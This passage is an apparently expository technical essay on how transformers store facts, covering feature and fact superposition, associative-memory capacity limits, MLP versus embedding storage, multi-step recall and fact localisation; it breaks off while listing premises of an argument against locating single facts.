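Researchers use the word superposition for two different things, and the better known is superposition of features. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, define it as representing more features than there are dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as a mention of France, and the model represents it as a direction in the space of its internal vectors. In n dimensions, only n directions can all be perpendicular to each other. If they only have to be nearly perpendicular, the number that fits grows exponentially with n. For example, two random directions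 in 1,000 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.03, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. (The overlap is the dot product of two vectors of length 1.)

The drawback is that when one feature is active, features with overlapping directions look slightly active too. To see when a network overlaps features despite this, Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were always active, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, spaced evenly like the corners of a pentagon.

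The pentagon's geometry explains why it matters that features are rarely active. If one feature is active with strength 1, its two neighbors each get a value of 0.31 and the two features on the far side each get −0.81. The network ends with a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, and subtracting a small constant first removes the 0.31 as well. But if two features that aren't neighbors are active together, each gets only 0.19, while the inactive feature between them gets 0.62. When each feature is absent 90% of the time, two or more are active together in only about 8% of cases, so these errors are rare enough to be tolerable. Without the ReLU, the network never represented more features than it had dimensions. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this applies to real networks.

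Superposition of facts means that the same weights store many facts, so each weight contributes to many of them. It concerns weights rather than directions.

A model can have superposition of features without superposition of facts. Suppose its residual stream has 1,000 dimensions and represents tens of thousands of subjects as overlapping directions, while its MLP layer has one neuron for each fact, like Beckmann and Queloz's idealized Golden Gate Bridge neuron. The features are in superposition, but each neuron's 2,000 input and output weights are used for only one fact. The reverse is also possible, even in a matrix with only four weights.

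### A matrix as a memory

A linear associative memory is a matrix W that multiplies an input vector e, standing for France, say, and returns a vector close to the output u, standing for Paris. It has only one input, so it can store a single relation such as "capital of", or else e has to represent the subject and relation together. Teuvo Kohonen described the simplest way to build one in 1972. For each association, one multiplies every number in u by every number in e, which gives a matrix written u eᵀ, and adds up these matrices:

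W = u₁e₁ᵀ + u₂e₂ᵀ + … + u_p e_pᵀ

Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, note that one step of gradient descent on a simple loss produces the same matrix, so training can find it. They call the sum a superposition of these products.

For example, take the perpendicular inputs (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), with the outputs (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, −0.8). The four weights are then:

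| Weight | Part from the first fact | Part from the second fact | Stored value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1, column 1 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| Row 1, column 2 | 0.64 | −0.36 | 0.28 |
| Row 2, column 1 | 0.36 | −0.64 | −0.28 |
| Row 2, column 2 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.96 |

Every weight contains part of both facts, so the facts are in superposition, but the features aren't, because there are only two inputs in two dimensions and they are perpendicular. Multiplying W by either input gives exactly the right output. If the inputs had been (1, 0) and (0, 1), each fact would have had its own column of W. Elhage and colleagues treat alignment with the coordinates as a separate property from superposition.

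A memory whose inputs don't overlap at all can't hold much, because d dimensions have only d perpendicular directions. Nichani and colleagues prove that a d-by-d matrix stores just d associations if each vector is a single 1 among zeros. If the vectors are random, and so overlap slightly, it can store close to d² associations, up to logarithmic factors. For d = 1,000, that means tens of thousands of associations instead of a thousand.

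### Signal and cross-talk

When the inputs have length 1 but overlap, multiplying W by one of them gives

W e_i = u_i + the sum over all other facts k of (e_k · e_i) u_k

The first term is the signal. The sum is the cross-talk, which consists of every other stored output multiplied by the overlap between its input and the one presented. Each possible output vector is scored by its dot product with the result, and the highest-scoring vector is the answer. The decoding margin is the correct vector's score minus the highest wrong score, and recall fails if the margin is negative.

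The following vectors all have length 1:

| Country | Input | Capital | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | (1, 0) | Paris | (1, 0) |
| Italy | (0.6, 0.8) | Rome | (0, 1) |
| Spain | (0.6, −0.8) | Madrid | (−0.6, 0.8) |

The matrix at first stores only the facts for France and Italy, whose inputs overlap by 0.6. Presenting France returns Paris plus 0.6 times Rome, or (1, 0.6), so Paris scores 1 and Rome scores 0.6. Presenting Italy gives Rome 1 and Paris 0.6. Despite this large cross-talk, both answers are right by a margin of 0.4.

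Now add Spain. Its input overlaps with France's by 0.6 as well, so presenting France also returns 0.6 times Madrid, which is (−0.36, 0.48). Madrid's vector points partly away from Paris and mostly towards Rome, so this lowers the score for Paris to 0.64 and raises the score for Rome to 1.08. The scores for all three countries are:

| Input | Paris | Rome | Madrid | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0.64 | 1.08 | 0.48 | Rome (wrong) |
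| Italy | 0.768 | 0.776 | 0.16 | Rome (right) |
| Spain | 0 | 0.52 | 0.416 | Rome (wrong) |

The memory now gives Rome as the capital of France, although nobody stored that.

But a matrix of this size can store all three facts. The matrix with rows (1, 3) and (0, 4) recalls every capital correctly. For example, it gives Italy a score of 3.2 for Rome and 3 for Paris. The simple sum failed because it adds each fact without adjusting for the others. The capacity of a matrix is therefore the number of associations that the best possible W can store, which may be much larger than the number stored by the sum.

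### The limit

Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, and Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, found this number for random vectors. They consider p associations in a d-by-d matrix, with each output belonging to exactly one input, and require the matrix to get every one right. For large matrices, the limit is

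p log p / d² = 1/2

where log is the natural logarithm. Below the limit, a matrix that recalls everything almost certainly exists, and above it, almost certainly none does.

This is hard to prove because all the inputs share one list of possible outputs, so the direction of Rome's vector affects the requirements for every country at once. Giorlandino and colleagues therefore studied a "decoupled" version, in which each country has its own list of capitals, drawn at random and independently of the others. A matrix chosen without looking at the data then gets each country right with probability 1/p, and all p of them with probability (1/p)^p, or e^(−p log p). Training can adjust d² weights to overcome these odds, which suggests that p log p can grow in proportion to d².

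Giorlandino and colleagues first derived the value of 1/2 for the decoupled version with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that usually gives correct answers but isn't rigorous. In simulations, the original and decoupled versions began to fail at the same point. Barnfield and colleagues had independently conjectured the same value for the original problem and later proved it. Giorlandino and colleagues then built on that approach to prove the value for the decoupled version.

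A rough calculation also gives 1/2. Each stored fact adds a random amount of around 1/d to a wrong answer's score, and p such amounts add up to a typical size of √p/d. The highest of p random scores is about √(2 log p) times the typical size. The signal is about 1, so the highest wrong score catches up with it when

√p/d · √(2 log p) = 1

Squaring both sides gives the limit. The factor √(2 log p) is correct only with natural logarithms, which confirms how to read the formula.

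The simple sum recalls every association only up to p log p / d² = 1/8. Cross-talk changes the scores of both right and wrong answers, and among thousands of associations, it will lower the right answer's score and raise a wrong one's in some cases. Between 1/8 and 1/2, the sum still recalls all but a few associations.

Barnfield and colleagues use this in their proof. They set aside a small share of the coordinates and store every association in the rest with the simple sum. Then they find the associations whose margin is too small, which make up a vanishing fraction of the total, and add a correction for each in the reserved part. This works up to 1/2. To show that nothing works beyond 1/2, they write each comparison between a right and a wrong answer as a requirement on W, and prove that some combination of the requirements cancels out to zero, so no matrix can satisfy them all.

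Matrices trained in the usual way reach high capacity differently. Giorlandino and colleagues found that training leaves the wrong scores spread in a bell curve, much as in the simple sum, but gathers the right scores just above the highest wrong ones. With d = 1,000 and p at the limit, the highest wrong score is about 4.6 times the typical size of a wrong score. The simple sum's right scores would also average about 4.6 on this scale, but they would typically vary by 1 in either direction, so many of them would fall below the highest wrong score.

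### The limit in bits

The limit converts to bits with some arithmetic. The p associations contain p · log₂(p) bits, and log₂(p) is log p divided by 0.693, so at the limit

bits per weight = 1/2 ÷ 0.693 = 0.72

For d = 1,000, p log p has to equal 500,000, so the matrix can store about 46,500 associations. Each contains 15.5 bits and takes up the equivalent of 21.5 weights. The simple sum would manage about 13,200. (The count of bits is slightly generous. Because no two inputs share an output, the associations contain about 9% less information at this size.)

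The formula is exact only for infinitely large matrices, and real ones hold more than it predicts. Barnfield and colleagues conjecture that a more accurate version is

d² = p · (2 log p − 3 log log p)

They derived this from a simplified model. In simulations with matrices of seven sizes, the best fit had −2.97 instead of −3. For d = 1,000, the corrected formula gives about 66,700 associations, or 1.07 bits per weight, nearly 50% more than without the correction. Giorlandino and colleagues, who tested matrices with d up to 512, also found that capacity approaches the limit very slowly from above.

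Even the higher figure is about half of the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured. The two figures don't have to agree, because the linear memory has random, fixed embeddings. Nichani and colleagues justify this by noting that a network uses its embeddings for many purposes, so they can't be tailored to one matrix's task. But a language model can adjust its embeddings during training to hold information about facts, and its MLP layers aren't linear.

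Allen-Zhu and Li also count partly learned facts, whereas the limit of 1/2 requires perfect recall. This difference seems to matter less. Barnfield and colleagues also calculate the capacity when the right answer only has to rank near the top. If the top 1% is good enough, their formula gives about 123,000 associations for d = 1,000, with a vanishing fraction of failures. That is more than twice as many as under perfect recall, but narrowing the answer down to 1% of the options provides only 6.6 bits per association, so the matrix stores only slightly more information, 0.82 bits per weight.

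The limit also depends on every input having its own output. Nichani and colleagues warn that the capacity may otherwise be as low as d. If there are only two possible answers, as with the pronouns in the biographies, recall depends only on the difference between their scores. For every input, d numbers computed from W determine that difference, so the other directions in the matrix don't affect the answer.

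### Adding or removing a fact

Adding a fact to the simple sum means adding its matrix u eᵀ, and removing it means subtracting that matrix. Either operation changes nearly every weight. For d = 1,000 and 46,500 random associations, each of the million weights is typically about 0.2 in size, and adding or removing one fact typically changes it by about 0.001, or half a percent.

The effect on other facts follows from the formula for cross-talk. Adding fact h changes the score of output j for input i by

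(u_j · u_h) × (e_h · e_i)

Both overlaps are typically about 0.03, so the score changes by about 0.001, compared with a signal of 1. The score for the new fact's own output changes more. Adding Italy changes the score for Rome by about 0.03 for every other country, because Rome's overlap with itself is 1. A single addition can therefore change only the few answers with very small margins. Tens of thousands of additions together produce the cross-talk that limits the memory.

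In the three-country example, adding one fact did far more damage because the vectors overlapped so much. Real embeddings aren't random either, since similar things tend to have similar vectors. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometry-Based Capacity Theory for Finite-Feature Associative Memory*, calculate the effect for memories that are sums of this kind, with a step beforehand that turns each input into a list of random features. If the outputs are unrelated to each other and the number of features is large, the overlap between the retrieved vector and the right output is about

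1 / √(1 + the sum of the squared similarities to all other inputs)

With 100 other inputs whose similarity is 0.03, the overlap with the right output is about 0.96. If the similarity is 0.3, the overlap falls to 0.32, and adding more features doesn't help. Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on artificial data, photographs and medical scans, not on language models. A low overlap doesn't always produce a wrong answer, because the right output may still have the highest score, but it leaves less room for error.

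In a trained matrix, one can't simply subtract u eᵀ, because training adjusted the weights for all the facts together. Barnfield and colleagues calculated how the matrix would differ if one fact, h, had been missing from the start. They did this for a memory trained to rank right answers near the top, with p growing in proportion to d². The difference is approximately

s · H⁻¹[u_h e_hᵀ]

H describes how steeply the training loss for the remaining facts rises when the weights change in each direction, so H⁻¹ adjusts the simple product for what the matrix already stores. The scores for the other facts change by at most about 1/d, apart from slowly growing factors, much as in the simple sum. The number s lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks as the fact's margin grows, so a fact that the memory recalls easily changes the trained weights less than one it barely recalls.

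## Storage in MLP weights and storage in subject embeddings

In the calculations for a single matrix, the vectors for subjects and answers, such as France and Paris, are fixed, and the weights that connect them store every fact. But a transformer's embedding table is also trained, and in the largest models of Basareh and colleagues that table made up 99% of the parameters. So there are two accounts of where a transformer stores its facts. In one, the facts are in the MLP weights, and the subject's vector is only used to look them up. In the other, the subject's vector contains the facts, and the MLP selects the one needed to answer the question.

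### Neurons as keys and values

The first account goes back to Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2021), who described MLP layers as key-value memories. A neuron's input weights are its key and its output weights are its value. If the incoming vector matches the key, the neuron activates and adds its value to the residual stream. In *MLPs are Hebbians*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) take this work to assume that individual neurons store facts, like Beckmann and Queloz's idealized neuron for the Golden Gate Bridge.

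In *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026) built a memory of this type by hand. Every subject, relation and answer has a vector perpendicular to all the others, and each neuron squares its input. Each subject-answer pair has three neurons. The first neuron's key is the subject's vector plus the vectors of any relations that link the pair, and its value is the answer's vector. The other two neurons recover the relation or the subject when the question leaves out one of those instead of the answer.

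Suppose the input is the sum of the vectors for Marie Curie and nationality. The neuron for Curie and Poland matches both parts, so it contributes 2² = 4 to the score for Poland. Every other country scores 2, because one neuron matches only Curie and another matches only nationality, and each contributes 1. (In this set-up, no two people share a nationality.)

Huang and colleagues chose this design because it is easy to analyze, but it wastes space. With 1,000 subjects and 1,000 possible answers, it has 3 million neurons, even if there are only ten relations and therefore only 10,000 facts to store.

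### An MLP as an associative memory

An MLP can store far more if each neuron contributes to many facts. Nichani and colleagues showed this by extending the simple sum of products from one matrix to an MLP with m neurons. The input weights are random. The output weights are a sum over all the facts, so every neuron has a part in every fact. For a subject with vector e, the output is approximately

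the sum over all stored facts k of (e_k · e)^q · u_k

where u_k is the answer's vector. In a single matrix, the overlap between two subjects enters this sum as it is. Here it is raised to a power q. A typical overlap of 0.03 becomes 0.0009 when squared, while a subject's overlap with itself is still 1. A wider MLP can use a higher power, which makes the cross-talk from each fact smaller and leaves room for more facts. Nichani and colleagues prove that the number of facts can grow in proportion to m · d, apart from logarithmic factors, where d is the length of the vectors. The MLP has 2md weights, so capacity is roughly proportional to its size.

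They also found that the facts don't have to be stored in the MLP. In their test, a one-layer transformer reads a subject and a relation hidden among noise tokens and must give the answer. They prove that it can get every fact right if it has either enough attention weights or enough MLP weights. When they trained models on 32 subjects and 32 relations, a model with fewer MLP weights could compensate with more attention weights. Only a minimum number of attention weights was indispensable, because the model needs attention to pick out the subject and the relation.

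Logarithmic factors can be large. Counting bits shows that F random facts need at least on the order of F log F parameters. According to Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, the construction in the proof by Nichani and colleagues needs (log F)¹¹ times as many parameters. For a million facts, that factor is over a trillion. The difference was much smaller when Dugan and colleagues built both kinds of MLP, with theirs needing 5 to 150 times fewer parameters.

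Their design gives each possible answer a short random code, whose length grows with the logarithm of the number of answers. The first part of the MLP, the encoder, turns a subject's vector into the code of its answer. The last matrix, the decoder, expands the code into a full-length vector that gives the right answer the highest score. The encoder needs about two parameters for each number it produces exactly, but it only has to produce a few numbers per fact instead of d. This reduces the total number of parameters to the order of F log F.

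The number of facts an MLP can store also depends on how crowded the answer vectors are. Suppose one answer has the vector (1, 0) and another has (2, 0). If the first answer is correct and the MLP outputs (1, 0), the first answer scores 1 and the second scores 2, so the wrong answer wins. The MLP should output (−1, 0) instead, which gives scores of −1 and −2. Dugan and colleagues define a measure of crowding, called decodability, based on the margins by which the best possible outputs would score the correct answers above the others. In their tests, decodability predicted the size of MLP needed to store a fixed number of facts with an R² above 0.97, for both constructed and trained MLPs.

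Garcia and colleagues, a group with many of the same members, reached the same F log F growth with the simple sum, which they call a Hebbian memory. They applied it to the neurons' activations instead of the original subject vectors. Each neuron multiplies two random projections of its input. If φ(k) is the list of activations for subject vector k, and v is the vector of that subject's answer, the output matrix is the sum of v φ(k)ᵀ over all facts. The result approximates a memory that uses the squared overlaps between subject vectors.

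They also prove that any MLP can be written in this form. Take F example inputs x_i with the MLP's outputs y_i, and let Σ be the average of φ(x_i) φ(x_i)ᵀ. Then for any input z,

MLP(z) = (1/F) · the sum over i of y_i · K(x_i, z), where K(x, z) = φ(x)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ(z)

The output is therefore a sum of the example outputs, each multiplied by the similarity K between its input and the new one. This holds because each y_i is the output matrix times φ(x_i), so the sum produces Σ, which cancels with Σ⁻¹. Because this is an algebraic identity, it applies to every MLP for which Σ has an inverse, including one that stores only grammar. It makes the margins of an MLP much easier to study, but it doesn't show that training stores facts by adding them up.

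### Margins and noisy queries

The margin of fact i over a wrong answer j splits into signal and cross-talk, as it does for a matrix:

margin = (v_i − v_j) · v_i × K(k_i, k_i) + the sum over all other facts t of (v_i − v_j) · v_t × K(k_t, k_i)

If the vectors are random, the signal is about 1. The activations for two different subjects typically have a similarity of about 1/√m, and two answers overlap by about 1/√d, so each other fact adds a random amount of around 1/√(md), compared with 1/d in a single matrix. These amounts add up in the same way as before, and Garcia and colleagues prove for their construction that

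smallest margin ≥ 1 − C · √(F log F / (md))

where C is a constant. Making the layer four times as wide halves the cross-talk, while doubling the number of facts raises it by slightly more than 40%.

The margin stays positive as long as md is larger than a constant times F log F, so an MLP with W weights can store on the order of W / log W facts. Each fact contains log₂(F) bits, so this agrees with a fixed number of bits per parameter. But the theory doesn't determine that number, so it can't explain why Allen-Zhu and Li measured 2. It also assumes that parameters have unlimited precision. With limited precision, Garcia and colleagues can only guarantee that the total bits are within a further logarithmic factor of the minimum.

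A trained MLP needs fewer parameters than any of these constructions. The best version by Garcia and colleagues fits each matrix to the facts instead of choosing it at random, and still needs 6 to 10 times as many parameters as an MLP trained in the usual way. The capacity of the two papers' designs also grows at the same rate, although the designs work differently, so we can't infer from that rate which mechanism, if either, a trained MLP uses.

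As in a single matrix, similar subjects make the cross-talk worse. In the general version of the bound, three factors multiply the cross-talk: how crowded the subjects are, how crowded the answers are, and how strongly the two tend to coincide. The number of parameters needed grows with the square of the product of these factors, so if similar subjects double the cross-talk, the MLP needs four times as many parameters.

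Inside a transformer, an MLP needs more than a barely positive margin, because attention rarely delivers exactly the vector for France. It usually mixes in a little of the surrounding words. Garcia and colleagues tested this effect with sequences of junk tokens that contain one key, where the model has to give the matching value at the end. They trained the attention part first, froze it, and then inserted MLPs of increasing width that had learned the facts separately. An MLP on its own recalled every fact as soon as its smallest margin was positive, but the whole transformer block needed a wider MLP with a margin clearly above zero. The largest error in the vectors from attention, which they call the attention noise ceiling, increased with longer stretches of junk.

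The small matrix that stored only the capitals of France and Italy shows why. Given the exact vector for France, (1, 0), it scores Paris 0.4 higher than Rome. If attention delivers (1, 0.6) instead, Paris scores 1 and Rome scores 1.08, so the matrix gives the wrong capital even though its weights haven't changed.

How much noise a memory tolerates depends on its margin and on how sharply its output changes with its input. In experiments by Dugan and colleagues, spreading out crowded answer vectors before storing the facts cut the number of parameters their MLPs needed by a factor of up to 32, but it also made the output change more sharply, and transformers had more trouble using the resulting MLPs. An MLP tested on its own can therefore store more facts than a transformer can retrieve from it.

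In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, a blog post about the work, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues list what they had to change to make a transformer read facts from a ready-made MLP. They removed the residual connections so that information couldn't bypass the MLP, and fixed two of the attention matrices so that attention couldn't store the facts instead. They expect that others can relax these restrictions. But because the restrictions were needed, the experiments show only that an MLP can hold a transformer's facts, not that a transformer would store them there if all of its parameters were trained.

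### Facts in the subject's vector

The second account starts from a report by Noroozizadeh and colleagues (2025) that transformers with trained embeddings memorize "geometrically", meaning that related entities get correlated vectors and the arrangement of the vectors comes to reflect the stored relations. They write in the paper's title that "it is unclear why".

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, worked out how a model could recall facts this way. They consider N subjects and R relations, with answers drawn at random from a pool of N entities shared by all the relations. Every entity gets a random code of 6 · log₂(N) numbers, each +1 or −1. The vector for France consists of the code for Paris, the code for the euro, the code for French and so on, one block per relation, followed by a slot containing 0. The vector for a relation is zero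 except in that last slot, which holds the relation's number, such as 1 for "capital".

Attention adds the two vectors, so the MLP receives all of France's answers and the number of the relation. For a question about relation j, the MLP shrinks every entry in block b towards zero by 2 · |j − b|, stopping at zero. When the question is about the capital, the code for Paris in the "capital" block passes through unchanged. The entries in every other block have size 1 and shrink by at least 2, so they become zero. The MLP needs no information about France or Paris to do this.

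The vectors need a length of

d = 6 · R · log₂(N) + 1

or O(R log N) for short. For 4,096 subjects and 16 relations that comes to 1,153 numbers, and doubling the number of subjects adds only 96. One can also describe the vector for France as a sum of attribute vectors, each of which is zero outside its own block. A trained model doesn't have to keep the blocks apart and can use overlapping directions instead.

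The selector can be an MLP, but a version with one attention head per relation also works. If no two relations share any answers, the facts can be stored in the vectors of the answers. Ravfogel and colleagues give Paris a vector made of a code for France followed by a code for "capital", so adding the vectors for France and "capital" produces the vector for Paris without an MLP.

To test whether training produces something similar, they trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects. With 16 relations, models with trainable embeddings recalled every fact at a vector length of 128. Models whose subject input vectors were frozen at their random starting values needed a length of 512.

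The difference between trainable and frozen embeddings grows with the number of subjects. Ravfogel and colleagues searched for the shortest vectors that gave 95% accuracy with eight relations and between 128 and 32,768 subjects. With trainable embeddings, the vector length d grew with the logarithm of the number of subjects, as the theory predicts. With frozen embeddings, d grew in proportion to the number of subjects when the MLP had a fixed 64 neurons, and in proportion to the square root of that number when the MLP had 4d neurons. The number of MLP weights is proportional to d in the first case and to d² in the second, so in both cases the number of weights grew in proportion to the number of facts, as the first account predicts for fixed random vectors.

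Several tests suggest that the models with trainable embeddings stored facts in the subjects' vectors. For each relation, Ravfogel and colleagues fitted a single matrix to turn a subject's vector into the vector of its answer, then tested it on held-out subjects. The matrix was almost always right when the model had enough capacity, but accuracy was at chance when the embeddings were frozen. Because the facts were random, the matrix could not have given the right answers for held-out subjects unless their vectors contained the information. The researchers also made small changes to a subject's representation that were meant to alter its answer for only one relation. The model's answer for that relation usually changed as intended, and its other answers mostly stayed the same.

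In the most telling test, researchers replaced all of a trained model's facts with new random ones without retraining any of its weights. They used the fitted matrices to calculate a vector for each subject that encoded its new answers, then put those vectors into the embedding table. The model got a substantial share of the new facts right, though not all of them. An MLP that had stored the old facts would have answered at chance, so this one must have learned a general way of selecting an answer.

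When the vectors are too short, the two kinds of model also make different mistakes. The table compares models with similar accuracy on 4,096 subjects and 16 relations:

| Subject embeddings | Vector length | Accuracy | Share of errors that give another attribute of the same subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainable | 24 | 6% | 78% |
| Frozen | 128 | 7% | 10% |
| Trainable | 48 | 59% | 84% |
| Frozen | 256 | 55% | 39% |

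By chance, the share would be 0.37%. A trainable model that gets France's capital wrong will usually name France's language or currency instead. Ravfogel and colleagues compare these errors to those of real models that confuse one capital with another, but the comparison doesn't fit well because naming a similar country's capital is a different type of error, which made up only about 3% of the trainable models' mistakes. In a real model, the answers to different relations are also different kinds of things, which probably makes it easier to rule out a currency when the question asks for a city.

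### Why the totals come out similar

A vector length that grows with the logarithm of N sounds like a huge saving over an MLP whose size grows with the number of facts. But the embedding table has a row for every subject, so its size is

N · d ≈ 6 · N · R · log₂(N)

There are N · R facts, so this is again the number of facts times a logarithm. It must be, because moving random facts from the MLP to the embedding table changes where their bits are stored without reducing the number of bits needed.

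The two accounts look so different because they use different measures of model size. Nichani and colleagues leave the embeddings out of their lower bound, which is reasonable when the embeddings are random and contain no facts. Huang and colleagues say that in the construction by Ravfogel and colleagues, the required model size grows only logarithmically with the number of subjects, which is true only if we leave out the table that contains all the facts.

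At a vector length of 64, a model with trainable embeddings recalled 99% of its 65,536 facts. Each fact contains about 10.6 bits, slightly less than log₂(4,096) because no two subjects share an answer to the same relation. The input and output tables and the weights between them have about 565,000 parameters, so the model stored roughly 1.2 bits per parameter. This is the same order of magnitude as Allen-Zhu and Li's figure of 2 bits, although no one tuned these models to reach the maximum.

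Storage in subject embeddings needs less computation than storage in MLP weights. For each token, a model reads one row of the embedding table but multiplies by every weight in an MLP layer. Ravfogel and colleagues note that this advantage has recently motivated architectures with an embedding table at every layer.

### Questions with several steps

The location matters more when a question combines facts, such as "Who is the mother of the wife of x?" If the facts are in the embedding table, the identity of the wife's mother is stored in the wife's row. The model reads rows only for the tokens in the text, and the wife's name isn't in the text. It can extract her identity from the row for x, but it can't then look up her row in the same pass.

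One solution is to store the answers to all combined questions in advance. With ten relations, there are 1,000 possible three-step questions about each subject, so the subject's vector has to contain 1,000 answers instead of ten. For 4,096 entities, the formula gives vectors of about 72,000 numbers instead of 720. The other solution is to use MLPs as lookup tables. To find the mother of a man's wife, one layer finds the wife and the next finds her mother, and each layer needs a number of neurons proportional to the total number of facts. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a transformer answering in one pass needs either long subject vectors or large MLPs, though their lower bound is loose for vectors of intermediate length.

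A model can avoid this problem by writing down the intermediate steps, which is called chain-of-thought. Once it has written the wife's name, that name is a token in the text, and the model reads her row like any other. One layer is then enough for any number of steps, with vectors only slightly longer than those needed for simple questions.

Training results are consistent with this. Ravfogel and colleagues trained models on 2,048 subjects, with vectors of length 256, up to 16 relations and up to four steps. With trainable embeddings and chain-of-thought, the models were almost perfect in every combination. Without chain-of-thought, accuracy fell sharply as the number of steps and relations grew. With frozen embeddings, the models failed at nearly everything, even with chain-of-thought. But all these models had only one layer, so they couldn't have used a chain of lookup tables. A deep model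 whose MLPs store facts could do so across its layers in a single pass.

### Evidence from pretrained models

Every entity in the experiments above has its own token, as in the study by Basareh and colleagues, whereas real names are made up of tokens that many people share. Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies of a million people use only 3,275 different tokens. Even at GPT-2 small's vector length of 768, the embedding rows for these tokens contain only 2.5 million numbers, so each number would have to hold about 22 bits to store all 55 million bits of facts. A 16-bit number can't hold 22 bits, so most of the facts must have been in the attention and MLP weights.

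Ravfogel and colleagues therefore suggest that in real models, the sum of attributes may form at a later layer, once the model has read the whole name. They looked for it in five pretrained models with half a billion to 14 billion parameters, using facts about people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages. For each relation and layer, they trained a linear map from the model's internal vector at the end of the subject's name to the output vector for the first token of the answer. They then checked whether the map's output ranked the right token first among the entire vocabulary.

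At the best layer, it did so for 58 to 66% of the facts about people and 33 to 46% of those about films, depending on the model. Claude, Anthropic's language model, had compiled these facts, so the researchers repeated the test with facts from Wikipedia and Wikidata, using only those that each model knew. The map was right 53 to 55% of the time, compared with 14 to 18% for always giving the most common answer. It did much better for the languages a person speaks (about 85%) than for the place of birth (30 to 40%).

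So much of what a model knows about a subject is available in a simple form at the subject's position, before the model needs it for an answer. This is weaker evidence than the tests on small models, because the researchers didn't test whether changing the vectors changed the answers. They themselves describe the findings as correlations.

The results also don't show that the facts are stored in the embeddings. The linear maps worked considerably less well on the initial embeddings than on later layers, which suggests that the layers in between add information. Early MLP layers may look up a subject's attributes and write them into the residual stream. The vector at a middle layer would then contain a sum of attributes, as the tests found, but the facts would be stored in the weights of those MLPs. Some of the signal in the initial embeddings probably comes from the names themselves. For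 example, "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti" suggests an Italian birthplace.

In a smaller experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer model on sentences about the same entities, with one token per word, until it had memorized almost all of them. Linear maps recovered 71% of the answers from the embeddings. In a similar experiment where each entity had a single token, the maps recovered more than 97%. A model seems to store facts in the embedding table when each row belongs to one subject, and to rely more on other weights when subjects have to share rows.

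### What would change with one weight, neuron or embedding

The accounts lead to different predictions about the effect of changing one part of a model. The predictions below follow from the constructions, so a trained model would match them only roughly.

| Change | Neurons reserved for one fact | Facts spread over the MLP weights | Facts in the subjects' vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alter one MLP weight slightly | Mostly affects one fact | Shifts the scores for nearly all facts a little | Affects a relation for every subject |
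| Remove one neuron | That fact is lost | Facts with very small margins are lost | One or more relations may fail for every subject |
| Replace a subject's embedding | The subject's facts are out of reach but still in the weights | The subject's facts are out of reach but still in the weights | The subject's old facts are gone, and the new vector can supply others |

In the memory that Huang and colleagues built, removing the neuron for Curie and Poland lowers Poland's score from 4 to 0 on the question of Curie's nationality, and the model names another country. The model still answers all other questions about nationality correctly. It can also still identify nationality as the link between Curie and Poland, because a different neuron handles that question.

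If the facts are spread over the MLP, one neuron out of thousands contributes only a tiny part of each score. Removing it has no visible effect on most facts, and no single neuron is responsible for Curie's nationality. Changing that fact alone would require small adjustments to many weights, whose effects nearly cancel out for all the other subjects.

In the construction that stores facts in the embeddings, removing a neuron can damage many answers even if that neuron stores no facts. Two neurons calculate how much to subtract from the block for capitals, one for lower-numbered relations and one for higher-numbered relations. If either is missing, the code for each country's capital leaks into answers to other questions about that country, such as its currency or language. The neuron only keeps each country's facts separate, but someone who saw this damage might conclude that it stored facts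 about every country.

Swapping the embeddings of France and Italy wouldn't distinguish between the accounts, because under both the model would answer questions about France with facts about Italy. Changing only part of France's vector is more informative. If the vector contains the facts about France, a suitable change would replace the capital without affecting the currency or the language, and the same method would work for every other country. If the vector is a random address, no direction in it represents the capital.

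One could run the same test at a middle layer of a pretrained model, on the last token of the subject's name, but it could show only that the model represents the capital separately from the country's other attributes by that layer. Finding out which weights supplied the capital would require examining the earlier layers.

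## Does dense storage rule out locating a single fact?

"Locating a fact" can mean several things. If a model stores about 2 bits of fact per parameter, whether a single fact can still have its own place depends on which meaning is used.

### What "locating" can mean

Researchers who report that they have located a fact may have found a causal location, which is a component whose disturbance changes the model's answer. Or they may have found a readable location, which is a direction in the activations (the model's internal vectors) from which a simple classifier can read the attribute. Correcting or deleting a single fact requires a separable location, which is a set of weights that can be changed to alter that fact and no other.

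A component can have a causal effect without containing the fact. Removing a radio's battery silences it, but the program isn't in the battery. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found a similar gap in language models. It used causal tracing, which corrupts a model's internal vectors, restores them one at a time and records which ones bring back the right answer. The results did not show which MLP layer to edit to replace a stored fact with a new one. For one related editing task, tracing results helped somewhat to predict success, but the choice of layer was a far better predictor. This is possibly because a later layer can override an earlier layer's answer.

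A readable location is a place in the activations, so it doesn't identify any weights. For example, Ravfogel and colleagues read attributes from the middle layers of pretrained models, but those attributes could have come from weights in any earlier layer.

A separable location for a fact is informative only if it is much smaller than the model. Garcia and colleagues changed facts in a transformer by replacing its whole MLP with one that stored the new facts. This changed the chosen facts almost perfectly and left the others alone, but it did not require locating any of them.

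### The argument from density

The case against locating single facts has four premises:

1. Facts are largely incompressible, so a model has to store each one.
2. The model is near its capacity.
3. At that density, each weight must serve many facts.
4. A fact whose weights also serve other facts has no clean location.

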